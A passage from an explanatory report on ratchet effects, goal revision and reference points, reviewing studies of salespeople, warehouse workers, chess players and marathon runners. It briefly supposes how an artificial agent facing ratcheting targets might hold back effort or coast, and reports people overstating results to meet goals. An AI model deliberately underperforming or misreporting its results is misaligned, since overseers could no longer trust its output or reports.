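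Freixas and colleagues say that a planner who could make a binding promise would never be worse off for making it. The promise can still allow the target to change. They cite a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that a planner who commits to a procedure for revisions does better than one with a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet effect. They suspect that planners fail to commit because a successor may ignore the promise, long-term plans are costly to design and new information keeps arriving.

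### How much do workers hold back?

In 1931 the researcher Stanley Mathewson quoted a worker whose rule was "never to work at anything like full capacity", because superiors come to expect whatever they find they can get. Researchers have found it hard to measure how common this is, and estimates range from almost nothing to a third of output.

The largest effect comes from Bojilov and colleagues' study of the Chilean drinks company CCU. About 65% of a salesperson's pay depended on performance, and most of that on sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors set the goals for about 320 salespeople as they saw fit. Some raised a goal sharply after a good month, and others hardly at all. The company then set everyone's goals by a single public formula that gave equal weight to the last three months' sales and to sales in the same month a year earlier.

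Sales improved the most among salespeople whose supervisors had tied goals most closely to past sales, as we would expect if they had been holding back. Sales rose by about 19% more after the change for each standard deviation increase in how closely the supervisor had tied goals to past sales. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that cutting the link entirely would raise sales by 34–39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no company could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever. Their estimates also suggest that going from no link to a weak one does twice as much damage as going from an average link to a strong one.

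The result depends heavily on that one reorganisation. Before it, salespeople under the stricter supervisors did not sell significantly less than the others, though few people changed supervisors in those months, so the comparison was imprecise. The second piece of evidence is that, in about half a million daily sales records, salespeople sold 8% less per day once they had reached 80–90% of the month's goal, 18% less just after passing it and 27% less beyond 120%. The slowdown after the goal could also be due to satisficing or to the commission, which stopped rising at 125% of the goal. Satisficing explains the slowdown before the goal less well.

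In an earlier experiment at the same company, described in *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete had the goals for wine and spirits shifted up or down by 15% for 53 salespeople over two months. The mix of sales didn't change on average, but this hid a difference between supervisors. Salespeople whose supervisors had no history of raising goals after good months sold relatively more of the product whose goal had become easier, as one would expect, while those whose supervisors did raise goals sold relatively less of it. Salespeople in their first year behaved as if they didn't know that goals would rise with sales.

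Tree planters also held back in experiments by Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer, which Bojilov and colleagues review. The planters cut their effort by about 20% when they learned that high earnings would lower their pay per tree, or that low productivity would raise it.

By contrast, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) found that warehouse workers held back almost no effort. The study randomly divided 1,294 new workers into two groups, both of which earned bonuses for speed relative to a target rate. For three weeks, one group knew that its speed would determine half of its next target rate, while the other faced fixed rates. The first group worked only 0.1% more slowly, a difference that could easily be chance. A model of fully rational workers predicted a slowdown of at least 5.5%. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers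 over ten months, the slowdown was 1.0%.

These workers cared about money, since introducing the bonus with fixed targets had raised their effort by about 12.5%. Most seem not to have noticed the effect on later targets. Abeler and colleagues tested this explanation online with workers from the same warehouse. Under the warehouse's scheme, 19% of them mentioned the effect on later targets when describing the best strategy, and effort responded to it only weakly. Under a simpler scheme that made the effect plain, 44% mentioned it and effort came close to the rational prediction. An artificial agent that can compute the consequences of its update rule wouldn't have this difficulty, so the warehouse result is weak evidence that such an agent would work at full capacity.

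Competition in the labour market can also remove the reason to hold back. In the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), the ratchet effect was substantial without such competition and nearly vanished with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. CCU was the country's main drinks producer and faced little competition for its staff, which may help to explain why the effect there was so large.

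A rising target is also less of a threat if it gets no harder to reach, which can happen when a lasting improvement raises an agent's ability by more than it raises the target. *The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys of managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. Their targets rose after good performance, but the managers who had performed well tended to find their next target easier, so the study rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was clearer where companies could make credible long-term commitments, as the theory predicts. Perceived difficulty is only the managers' own judgement, but it is more relevant than the size of the target to whether an agent has reason to hold back.

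### People who foresee getting used to more

People can face a similar problem, because what they consume now affects what will satisfy them later. Economists call this habit formation. *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) models a person who divides a fixed budget over several periods. Satisfaction depends on consumption minus a reference level, which combines what the person is used to with what peers consume. The level the person is used to follows past consumption by the same averaging rule as the targets above. But each further unit above the reference level adds less satisfaction, and a shortfall lowers satisfaction 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus raises it.

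A person who foresees getting used to what they consume should start low and spend more over time, whereas someone who never got used to anything would do best to spend the same amount in every period. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, the budget is 100 for ten periods, peers consume 10 per period, and the reference level is 80% of the person's own last consumption plus 20% of the peers'. One extra unit of consumption in the first period raises the next reference level by 0.8, so keeping later satisfaction unchanged takes another 0.8 units in the second period, 0.64 in the third and so on, for a total of about 4.5 units including the first. In the last period, the same extra satisfaction takes just one unit.

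People often fail to foresee how far their reference level will move. They imagine their future tastes as too similar to their present ones, a mistake that economists call projection bias. Baucells and Sarin describe it with a single number, π:

predicted reference level = π × current level + (1 − π) × actual future level

A person with π at 0 predicts the reference level correctly, and a person with π at 1 expects it not to change. The table compares the best plan with the choices of someone whose π is 0.5. This person plans in the first period and revises the plan in each later one, as the reference level turns out higher than expected.

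| | Best plan with full foresight | First plan with projection bias | What the biased person actually consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Period 5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Period 9 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Period 10 | 23.1 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Total satisfaction | 11.7 | 21.1 expected | 8.4 |

Both people have the same 100 units to spend. The one with foresight spends less at first, which allows a steeper rise later, and spends much more in the last period because doing so can't reduce satisfaction in a later one. The biased person spends too much early on, has too little left for the planned rise and ends up with well under half the satisfaction expected.

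Projection bias also affects what people buy. In another example from Baucells and Sarin, a person divides a budget of 100 between a good that people get used to and a basic good, such as food or sleep, whose reference level stays fixed. The best plan is to spend 68% on the basic good, but a person with projection bias spends only 47%. They spend too much on the other good early on, and then have to keep spending on it to match the higher reference level. Their total satisfaction is 8.2, compared with 12 under the best plan.

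The budget in these examples is fixed, so spending can't grow without limit. But Baucells and Sarin suggest that disappointment may lead people to work harder for a higher income, hoping that more consumption will make them happier. If people again fail to foresee how much their reference level will rise, the extra income will disappoint them too.

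## How far do people raise their own goals after succeeding?

Planners and supervisors set most of the targets in the previous section. When people set their own targets, which psychologists call goals, nobody makes them aim higher after a success. Two well-known theories differ on whether they will.

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier applied control theory to human goals. In their account, a person works somewhat like a thermostat, comparing results with a goal and acting to close the gap. People also track how fast the gap is closing. A student who summarises more textbook pages than she planned is ahead of schedule and can ease off, which psychologists call coasting. If she falls behind, she speeds up. Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* that control theory also allows her to change the schedule itself,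 for instance by deciding to finish early. But such changes are slow and come mainly after repeated successes or failures.

Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts the opposite. People set a goal above their current performance, work to reach it and then set a higher one. Success strengthens their *self-efficacy*, the belief that they can manage a task, so a harder goal seems reachable. Failure weakens that belief, and they lower the goal.

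Even if Bandura is right about what people do after a single success, their goals need not keep rising. In the earlier calculations, one agent raised its target only after a success, and it levelled off unless near misses counted as successes.

### The meta-analysis

Theobald and colleagues collected studies in which people had at least one chance to revise a goal for a specific task. People generally raised their goals after success, or at least kept them, and lowered them after failure, as Bandura's theory predicts. Their meta-analysis combined 29 correlations from 21 studies between the gap (performance minus goal) and the revision (next goal minus current goal).

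| Outcomes covered | Number of correlations | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | .51 | .40 to .61 |
| Success only | 5 | .54 | .27 to .80 |
| Failure only | 7 | .43 | .20 to .65 |

The other 17 correlations mix successes with failures. In a further test, revision was weaker after failure than after success, by a margin that would arise about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. This is only weak evidence of ratcheting.

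A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose three people beat their goals by 2, 4 and 6 points and then raise them by 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, and it would still be 1 if they raised their goals by 11, 12 and 13, or lowered them by 3, 2 and 1. So a correlation of .54 after success doesn't show how far goals rose, or whether they rose at all, and Theobald and colleagues had to establish the direction separately. A lower correlation after failure also doesn't mean that people lower their goals by less than they raise them, which ratcheting requires. It may only mean that the size of a miss predicts the change in people's goals less well.

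There is also a statistical problem, which Theobald and colleagues acknowledge. Both measures subtract the current goal, so an unusually high goal makes both smaller. If the goal, the performance and the next goal were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the two differences would still correlate at .50, almost exactly the meta-analysis's average of .51. The shared goal produces a smaller correlation when goals persist from one round to the next, as real goals often do. Still, the .51 alone is weak evidence that people respond to their results at all.

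The evidence on success is also thin. Theobald and colleagues had five correlations for success alone. By comparison, Riddell's paper, *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment*, drew on 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulties.

### Experiments on goals and feedback

Experiments avoid the overlap problem if the researchers decide who succeeds. Tolli and Schmidt (2008), reviewed by Theobald and colleagues, manipulated the feedback people received on an anagram task. Positive feedback raised people's self-efficacy and then their goals, and negative feedback lowered both.

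In *Goal regulation across time*, Ilies and Judge (2005) ran eight-trial experiments with six samples of participants and three types of task. Participants received genuine or manipulated feedback about either their own performance or how it compared with other people's. They lowered their goals after negative feedback and, after positive feedback, raised them above what they had just achieved, which someone who only tried to close the gap between performance and goal would not do. Their mood after the feedback accounted for a substantial part of the effect. According to Theobald and colleagues, however, only participants with goals for their own performance raised them significantly after success. Participants who aimed for a standing relative to others did not, perhaps partly because no one can aim higher than first place.

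Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen tested the two theories in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* (1996). Over several trials, participants did as many or as few problems as they liked on each of four intellectual tasks, yet goals above past performance were "not uncommon", even after long experience with the tasks. A goal can end up above past performance because the person raises it or because their performance drops while the goal stays the same. The study separated these goal-driven and performance-driven cases, which matters because only a raised goal is evidence for Bandura's theory.

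People can also lower a goal while still aiming above their past performance, as when someone aims for 20, scores 12 and then aims for 16. This may explain an odd result in *Effects of regulatory focus and counterfactual thought on goal pursuit* (Nicklin, 2009), an experiment with 297 college students. Students lowered goals they had missed and raised goals they had beaten, in proportion to the gap. But most kept aiming above their past performance, and those who had fallen short did so more than those who had succeeded. A goal lowered after failure can therefore still improve performance.

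### Raising the goal while easing off

If people raise their goals because of self-efficacy, they should stop raising them once they no longer believe they can do better. The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good after success but mixed after failure, where only two of four studies found that confident people lower their goals less.

Control theorists question whether greater confidence improves performance. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, accept that hundreds of studies link self-efficacy to better performance. But several studies that followed the same people over time linked it to worse performance, which would make sense if people put less effort into goals they feel sure of reaching. Bandura and Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that nine meta-analyses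 and the large literature on goal setting contradict the idea that confidence is debilitating. This is strong evidence about the usual effect of confidence, but even if confident people outperform others, one person may not perform better as they grow more confident. The goal-revision meta-analysis doesn't settle this question either, because it doesn't separate differences between people from changes within a person.

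In two experiments reported in *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver found that people who made unexpectedly fast progress on a goal coasted, easing off on that goal and doing better on an alternative one. The second experiment showed that their good mood was a cause. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers who studied students' daily work reported that pride in past progress led to coasting, while enjoyment and enthusiasm did not.

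The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because a person can set a higher goal and still put less effort into it. Lin, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in an arithmetic experiment, reported in *The Dynamic Interplay Between Goal Setting, Performance, and Emotions in Self-Regulated Learning*. Participants who felt better after one round set slightly higher goals for the next but performed slightly worse in it.

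### Twenty rounds of arithmetic

The same experiment gives the clearest picture of how far goals move. Lin and colleagues had 357 people in the United Kingdom add and subtract three-digit numbers in twenty rounds of two minutes. Before each round, participants said how many problems they wanted to get right, and afterwards they saw their result. Lin and colleagues then fitted an equation much like the attainment discrepancy model:

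next goal = constant + share of last goal + *b* × (performance − last goal) + effect of emotion

The version that fitted best had separate values of *b* for success and failure. Each problem above the goal raised the next goal by about 0.27, while each problem below it lowered the next goal by about 0.48. Goals therefore responded more strongly to failure than to success, which is the opposite of both ratcheting and the hint in the meta-analysis.

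The payment scheme may explain this. Participants earned one point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. If they reached their goal, they also earned a bonus of ten times that goal. Someone who got eight right and none wrong would earn 88 points with a goal of eight, but only 8 points with a goal of nine. The scheme therefore rewarded aiming a little low, and people did so, with an average goal of 7.1 and an average result of 8.4. Without the bonus, they might have been less quick to lower their goals.

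Whether a target keeps climbing depends partly on whether success or failure moves it more. Suppose an agent's results vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and its target moves only by these two fractions of the gap. The target then hovers two or three points below 100. If the fractions are swapped, so that success counts for more, it hovers two or three points above. Neither target moves steadily away from 100 if the agent's ability is fixed, but if the agent can learn, the second target will keep drawing it upward, as the record target did.

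Performance rose with goals in the experiment. For each additional problem by which participants set their new goal above their last result, their next result was about 0.43 problems higher. This is an estimate of *h*, the fraction of the gap that the agent closes, which the earlier calculations set at 0.5. It may overstate the effect of goals, because participants chose their own. Someone who has just found a quicker method will aim higher and score higher, whether or not the goal helps.

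People may raise their goals more after succeeding when they care about the activity. Theobald and colleagues describe experiments by Wang and Mukhopadhyay (2012) in which success on tasks that people value for their own sake, such as working out or saving money, raised goals considerably, while failure lowered them less. On anagrams, failure lowered goals a lot and success hardly raised them. One of these experiments had only 42 participants, so the contrast needs to be replicated. In another study in the review, students who were poor at predicting their own grades tended to raise their goal for the next exam whether or not they had reached the last one.

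### Goals that add up to a total

Failure can raise a goal when daily goals are parts of a fixed total. Suppose a student has ten days to summarise 70 pages, so she starts with a goal of seven pages a day. If she manages ten on the first day, 60 remain, and she needs only about 6.7 a day from then on. If she manages four, she needs about 7.3. The update rule is:

next goal = pages left ÷ days left

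A reader who wants to finish 70 pages in ten days might set each day's goal by dividing the remaining pages by the remaining days. If she reads only five pages a day, her daily goal rises from seven to nine after five days and to 25 on the last day. The goal rises because she is falling behind, though the pattern looks like escalation, and it stops rising at the deadline. The total stays at 70 pages unless she raises that too.

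Theobald and colleagues use such additive goals to reconcile the two theories. When daily goals add up to a total, people should behave as control theory predicts, and otherwise as Bandura's theory predicts. The main evidence is a study by Campion and Lord (1982) of students working toward a course grade. Many who missed their target grade on one midterm aimed higher on the next to make up for it. They also lowered their overall course goal, but usually only after repeated failures. Only three studies in the review examined additive goals, so the explanation is plausible but poorly tested.

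Lin and colleagues analysed data from 305 German medical students who set daily goals for how many practice questions to answer while preparing for a state exam. The results fit control theory fairly well. After missing a goal, students tended to set a higher one, and the further they had fallen short, the more they raised it. But they also raised their goal slightly after beating it, when control theory predicts they would ease off. There was no fixed number of practice questions to finish, but the exam date was fixed, so a student who fell behind had less time to catch up.

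### Has anyone watched for long enough?

Most studies in the meta-analysis recorded goals only twice, mainly among university students. That is enough to detect a revision, but not to tell whether goals rise steadily over repeated revisions.

Results from the longer studies differ. In the arithmetic experiment, goals and performance both tended to rise over the twenty rounds, as expected when people are getting better at a task. The medical students took part for up to forty days, with about thirty days of data each on average. Their goals averaged about 93 questions a day and showed almost no trend. Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. Athletes who missed their goals by a wide margin were more likely to lower them, both for the next competition and for the season. According to Theobald and colleagues,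 the athletes lowered their goals more readily in the second half of the season, when little time was left.

None of these studies can show whether growth will continue or eventually stop. In the earlier calculations, the agent that eventually settled at 200 needs about 140 rounds to rise from 100 to 150. After 40 rounds it has reached about 118 and is still gaining about 0.4 points a round, compared with 0.5 at the start. A 40-day study of people could easily miss that slowdown amid the ordinary variation in their results.

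A plateau in goals can also come from the scale used to measure them. Many studies of students measure goals as grades, and a student who already has an A can't aim higher. Chess ratings have no fixed top and cover years of play, but they record results rather than the players' stated goals.

### What hard goals do to performance and conduct

A higher goal usually improves performance. In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research on their goal-setting theory, which they had built on hundreds of studies. People with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best, by an average of 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, depending on the meta-analysis. Performance rose with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment to the goal. In the calculations above, *h* would then be well above zero over a wide range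 before dropping sharply.

In the two experiments in *Make or break*, people facing harder goals on a demanding mental task completed more trials correctly and kept up their effort for longer, but they also felt more stress. Doing well reduced that stress.

People who fall short of a goal may lie about their results. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had people make words from sets of letters and then check their own work. Some had a specific goal, and others were only asked to do their best. Those who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than those doing their best, even when no money depended on it, and the effect was strongest among those who had just missed. Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) found that people with challenging goals also took more risks in gambles and negotiations. The goal serves as a reference point, so a safe option that falls short of it feels like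 a certain loss, and a gamble that might reach it becomes attractive.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that such side effects are systematic and that organisations prescribe goals too freely. In one of their cases, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and staff responded by overcharging customers and making unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied the same year that the critics relied heavily on anecdotes and neglected a much larger body of research, in which goal-setting researchers had themselves discussed the pitfalls.

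The reply is fair about cases like Sears, which can't show how often goals lead to fraud or what the staff would have done without them. It is less convincing against the word experiment, where the researchers decided who had a goal. That experiment used small stakes and fixed goals, so it doesn't show how people behave when a goal keeps rising. But participants overstated their results most when they fell just short, and someone who always aims slightly beyond their last result will often fall just short.

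## Does reaching a personal best lead to more effort or to stopping?

People tend to try harder when a personal best is within reach. After beating it, they are somewhat more likely to ease off or stop for a while. Both effects are modest and fit prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles.

### Why the next point matters most just below a target

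In prospect theory, the value of an outcome depends on its distance *x* from a reference point. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, use the common form:

value = *x*ᵅ if *x* is positive, and −λ × (−*x*)ᵅ otherwise

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 and α at 0.88. With these values, a result 10 points above the reference point is worth 7.6, while a result 10 points below it is worth −17.1. Losses weigh more than equal gains because λ is above 1. This loss aversion puts a kink in the value curve at the reference point. Because α is below 1, each further point in either direction counts for less than the one before, which economists call diminishing sensitivity.

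The formula gives the value of improving by one point from different starting positions:

| One-point improvement | Value added |
|---|---|
| From 10 below the reference point to 9 below | 1.5 |
| From 1 below to level | 2.25 |
| From level to 1 above | 1.0 |
| From 9 above to 10 above | 0.7 |

If every point takes the same effort, an agent with these values works hardest just below the reference point and less hard once it has passed it. Its motivation can recover if the reference point moves above its current performance, because only then is the next point worth 2.25 again. If the reference point only rises to match that performance, gaining a point is worth 1 and losing one subtracts 2.25, so the agent has more reason to defend its level than to raise it.

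*Reference dependence*, by Collins, explains that many of Kahneman and Tversky's examples took the status quo as the reference point. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argued that goals also act as reference points, producing both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006) proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. Goals and expectations can differ widely. In a survey of marathon runners that Allen and colleagues cite, only 26% achieved their goal, so most goals were not realistic forecasts. Goals and expectations may also change differently, since an expectation should adjust to results without any decision, while a goal can stay the same until the person changes it.

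### 133 million chess games

*Personal bests as reference points* (Anderson and Green, 2018) reports the largest test of whether personal bests are reference points. Anderson and Green analysed 133 million games that 70,000 people played on the Free Internet Chess Server between 2000 and 2015. The server updated a player's rating after every game, showed the player's best rating on a public page and sent a notification when the player beat it. Players usually gained 8 points for beating an equal opponent and lost 8 for losing to one. To make new bests meaningful, Anderson and Green left out each player's first 200 games and any games within 20 games of a previous best. They still observed 284,000 new bests.

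They compared players who had all just won a game, finishing either just short of their old best or just past it. Those who had passed it were 4.5 percentage points more likely to stop playing for at least an hour, a relative increase of 20%. The pattern was the same when stopping meant staying away for a day. Among players who stopped, the median gap before the next game was 816 minutes for those one point past their best and 752 minutes for those one point short.

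A new best raises the chance that a player stops from about 22% to 26%, so nearly three in four still carry on. The typical break is only about an hour longer. Anderson said in the University of Toronto's *Personal bests and why you stop after achieving them* that players don't drop out completely but "just leave it for a while."

Anderson and Green explain both effort and quitting with a simpler value curve than the one above. Each rating point has the same value, but being above the old best brings a bonus. Suppose the bonus is worth 4 points. Far from the old best, winning is worth 16 points more than losing. Close to it, the result also decides whether the player has the bonus, so the difference is 20 points and the player tries harder.

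Suppose the player wins half the time, and set effort aside. Just below the old best, another game offers an even chance of gaining the bonus, which is worth 2 points on average, while just above it the player has an even chance of losing the bonus and should stop unless enjoying the game is worth at least 2 points. A kink without a bonus wouldn't cause this sudden change because, with λ at 2.25, players one point below and one point above the best would be about equally reluctant to risk 8 points.

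The model also implies that the old best still matters after the player beats it. If the new rating immediately became the reference point, the player would have no bonus to protect and would have the same reason to play on as someone just short of a best. The jump in quitting therefore suggests that, for at least some players, the reference point changes more slowly than the displayed rating.

### Did the players really try harder?

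Anderson and Green couldn't observe effort directly, so they compared players' win rates with the usual win rate at the same rating difference, which is 50% against an equal opponent and 62% against someone rated 100 points lower.

Regression to the mean complicates this comparison. Ratings fluctuate around a player's true skill, so a player with an unusually high rating has probably been lucky and will tend to do worse than the rating predicts. This gap should grow as players approach their personal best. Their results did get worse relative to prediction as their ratings rose, but the decline stopped about 10 points short of their best, roughly the distance at which one win could beat it. Players at their personal best won about 1 percentage point more often than they would have if the decline had continued.

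Regression to the mean would lower the players' results here, so it can't explain why they did better than the trend. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on how the trend would have continued. Anderson and Green can't identify what the players did differently. The players may have concentrated harder, but they may instead have used a computer's help or picked overrated opponents.

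Players who carried on after a new best performed about as well as those just short of one. Anderson and Green think the players who carried on were probably pursuing another best. A second explanation follows from their model, in which a player just above the old best can lose the bonus for beating it and so has as much at stake as a player just below it. The players who carried on may also have been those who cared least about falling back.

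For comparison, Anderson and Green looked at ratings just above and below multiples of 100. Passing one raised the chance of quitting by 3.5 percentage points, also a relative increase of about 20%, but players just short of one did not perform better. Round numbers thus seem to affect when people stop but not how well they play.

González-Díaz, Palacios-Huerta and Abuín (2024), in *Personal bests and gender*, studied 22 million official games by more than 250,000 chess players. They found that men and women behave very differently around their personal bests, both in how well they play and in whether they take part. Using a single value of λ for everyone would hide such differences.

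### Runners and round numbers

Marathon runners often aim for round-number times. Allen and colleagues collected more than 9.5 million finishing times and found 51% more runners in the last minute before three hours than in the minute after it. At four hours the difference was 30%. Qualifying for the Boston Marathon can't explain the peak at three hours, because three hours was not a qualifying time between 2000 and 2013, when runners set more than 90% of these times. The peaks also appear in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no official pacesetters, so pacesetters can't explain them either.

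Marathon runners adjusted their effort near the end. Over the last 2.195 kilometres, those on course to finish in close to four hours slowed by 6–8% from their earlier pace, while those comfortably ahead of four hours, or too far behind to make it, slowed by 8–11%. Fatigue explains why nearly everybody slows down, but not why people about to finish in 3:58 slow down less than people about to finish in 3:50.

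A runner's previous time is a much weaker reference point. When Allen and colleagues followed runners who returned to the same marathon, they found very limited evidence that finishing times bunched around the earlier result. This casts some doubt on the idea that people automatically measure themselves against their last performance. However, a runner's last time in a given marathon may not be their personal best. *When Falling Just Short is a Good Thing* (Burdina and Hiller, 2021) also followed marathon runners over time and found that both round numbers and personal bests motivate them. Runners who narrowly missed a goal did better afterwards, while those who reached it did slightly worse.

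Owsley, Wu and Rowsey (2023) found the same pattern in a much larger study of school athletics, *The Dynamics of Motivation in Goal Pursuit*. They used 2.4 million 1,600-metre times from about 600,000 boys. Five minutes is a popular goal at that distance, so they compared boys whose new season's best was just under five minutes with boys who had just missed it. The two groups had nearly the same ability and should have been about equally lucky, so regression to the mean should affect them alike.

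Boys who had just broken five minutes were 4.0 percentage points less likely to improve in their next race and 2.8 points less likely to run it at all. Over the rest of the season, they ran 0.1 fewer races on average. Owsley and colleagues call this "slacking after success" and conclude that it does not persist. They report that a static model of reference points predicts the bunching of times just under five minutes but not the difference afterwards. To explain both, they needed a model in which motivation changes over time.

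The boys' slack also shows that protecting what they have isn't the only reason people ease off. A chess player who keeps playing can lose rating points, but a boy who has recorded a time of 4:59 keeps that personal best even if he is slower later.

### How the speed of the reset matters

If people push toward a target and ease off after reaching it, a moving target makes them alternate between bursts of effort and pauses. For example, an agent might gain five points a round until it reaches a target ten points above its starting level, then stop improving until the target rises to ten points above its new level.

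| Rounds before the target rises | Points gained in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 8 | 50 |
| The target never rises | 10 |

With no pauses, the agent climbs as steadily as it did under the ten-point stretch in the earlier calculations. Pauses of eight rounds cut its growth by four fifths. Growth still has no limit, even if each pause is longer than the last. If the first pause lasts one round and each later pause lasts twice as long as the one before, the agent gains 60 points in the first fifty rounds and 50 more in the next thousand. So pauses can make escalation very slow, but it stops only if the target eventually stops rising or the agent gives up.

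The studies give only rough clues about how fast real reference points move. In chess, beating a best that had stood for fewer than 20 games raised quitting by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for one that had stood longer. People who set bests in quick succession may pause less, perhaps because a recent best means less to them or because they are already looking to the next one.

Reference points can also fall quickly. Allen and colleagues found that marathon finishing times bunched just under round numbers even among runners who had been on course at halfway to beat that time by at least 15 minutes and then slowed down badly. The same happened at the 2007 Chicago Marathon, when the temperature approached 32°C and only 3.2% of the runners in one survey met their original goal. Many runners seem to have adopted an easier target within a few hours, which kept them trying when the old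 one was out of reach.

A personal best can't adapt downward in this way. As with the earlier record targets, luck tends to leave it above a player's usual level. The typical chess player was 118 points below their best, and only 3.7% of games were played within 30 points of the player's best. Extra effort appeared only when a single win could be enough, so a personal best probably made no difference to effort in most games.

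### What depends on loss aversion, and what doesn't

An agent that values every point equally, wherever its reference point is, would show neither bursts of effort nor pauses. Either pattern requires a value curve with a kink, a jump or diminishing sensitivity at the reference point. Allen and colleagues show that any of the three can make results bunch at that point, and they cite a study of marathon runners in which satisfaction with a finishing time showed all three.

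A minority of people may be enough to produce the pattern. When Allen and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the marathon results, the best match had 12% of runners caring about the three-hour mark and 6% about the four-hour mark. They caution that a few runners with strong feelings would produce much the same peaks as many with weak ones. The best match also put α at 0.23 and 0.15, far below 0.88. With values that low, interest fades quickly once a runner has passed the mark, so loss aversion is only part of the explanation.

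Men seem to respond to these marks more than women. *Do males differ from females in the way they set and meet goals?* found that male marathon runners cared more about beating a round number and had more energy left to speed up near the finish. Deutscher also found this difference in marathons, but no significant difference in professional tennis, where the reference point came from the previous year's results. How strongly people react may depend on the kind of reference point as well as the person.

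Across three studies in *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) found that people are often loss averse when they feel good about the reference point, but often care more about gains when they feel bad about it. Someone proud of a personal best may therefore try not to fall below it, while someone ashamed of a poor result may mostly want to improve on it. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) reviewed evidence for both patterns and suggested that people may use several reference points at once. A marathon runner who has just broken four hours might still be trying to beat a friend's time, and would then have no reason to pause.

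People can also ease off because they have something else to do. The participants who coasted in the experiments by Thürmer and colleagues had one goal for accuracy and another for speed, and a bonus depended on both. Anyone ahead on one goal could use their effort better on the other, even if they had no fear of a loss. An agent with a single goal lacks this reason to ease off, so it may do so less than people do.

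People can also quit after a failure. In *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*, Backus, Blake and Masterov studied bidders in online auctions who lost suddenly after leading. Each extra day in the lead made them 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace, presumably because they had come to expect to win. Bidders who had reason to expect defeat, because they had seen higher competing bids, did not show this effect. More experienced bidders were less sensitive to disappointment. A reference point that rises with success can therefore make the next failure painful enough for some people to give up altogether.

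## Does getting used to success make people want ever more?

The pleasure of a success usually fades, but that alone doesn't show that people must achieve more and more to feel as good again. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill" for this idea, and it combines two separate claims. The first is that feelings return to a baseline after good or bad events, which psychologists call *hedonic adaptation*. The second is that people's wants rise with what they have, and only this claim is about targets.

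Getting used to success and wanting more can each happen without the other. A woman who moves to a bigger house may stop noticing it within a year and still not want a larger one. Her neighbour may enjoy his house as much as he did on the first day and already be saving for a second one.

### Do feelings return to a baseline?

In the best-known study, from 1978, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The psychologist Dan Gilbert told a lecture audience that winners and paraplegics were equally happy after a year. Ten years later he admitted that he had misstated the study, as Collins recounts in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use*.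 The accident victims were clearly less happy, and the winners may have been happier than the comparison group, since groups of 22 are too small to reliably detect a difference below about 0.85 standard deviations. Nobody had measured the winners' or accident victims' happiness beforehand, so the study couldn't show whether it had returned to its earlier level.

Panel studies avoid this problem by interviewing the same people every year, so they record life satisfaction before and after an event. The psychologist Richard Lucas used large panels from Germany and Britain. On average, people's satisfaction rose around the time they married and returned to its old level within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*. The effect of disability lasted much longer. Lucas followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and after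 they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a shorter time. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Research by Ed Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, found that people had not fully adapted to unemployment even after many years.

*Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) proposed several revisions to the theory. People have different baselines, which are not emotionally neutral and can change. One person may have several, because pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions.

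Large lottery prizes seem to raise life satisfaction permanently. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed thousands of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had won little or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time. The difference was only a few hundredths of a standard deviation for every $100,000 won, so a study with 22 winners had almost no chance of detecting it. The effect on day-to-day happiness was even smaller.

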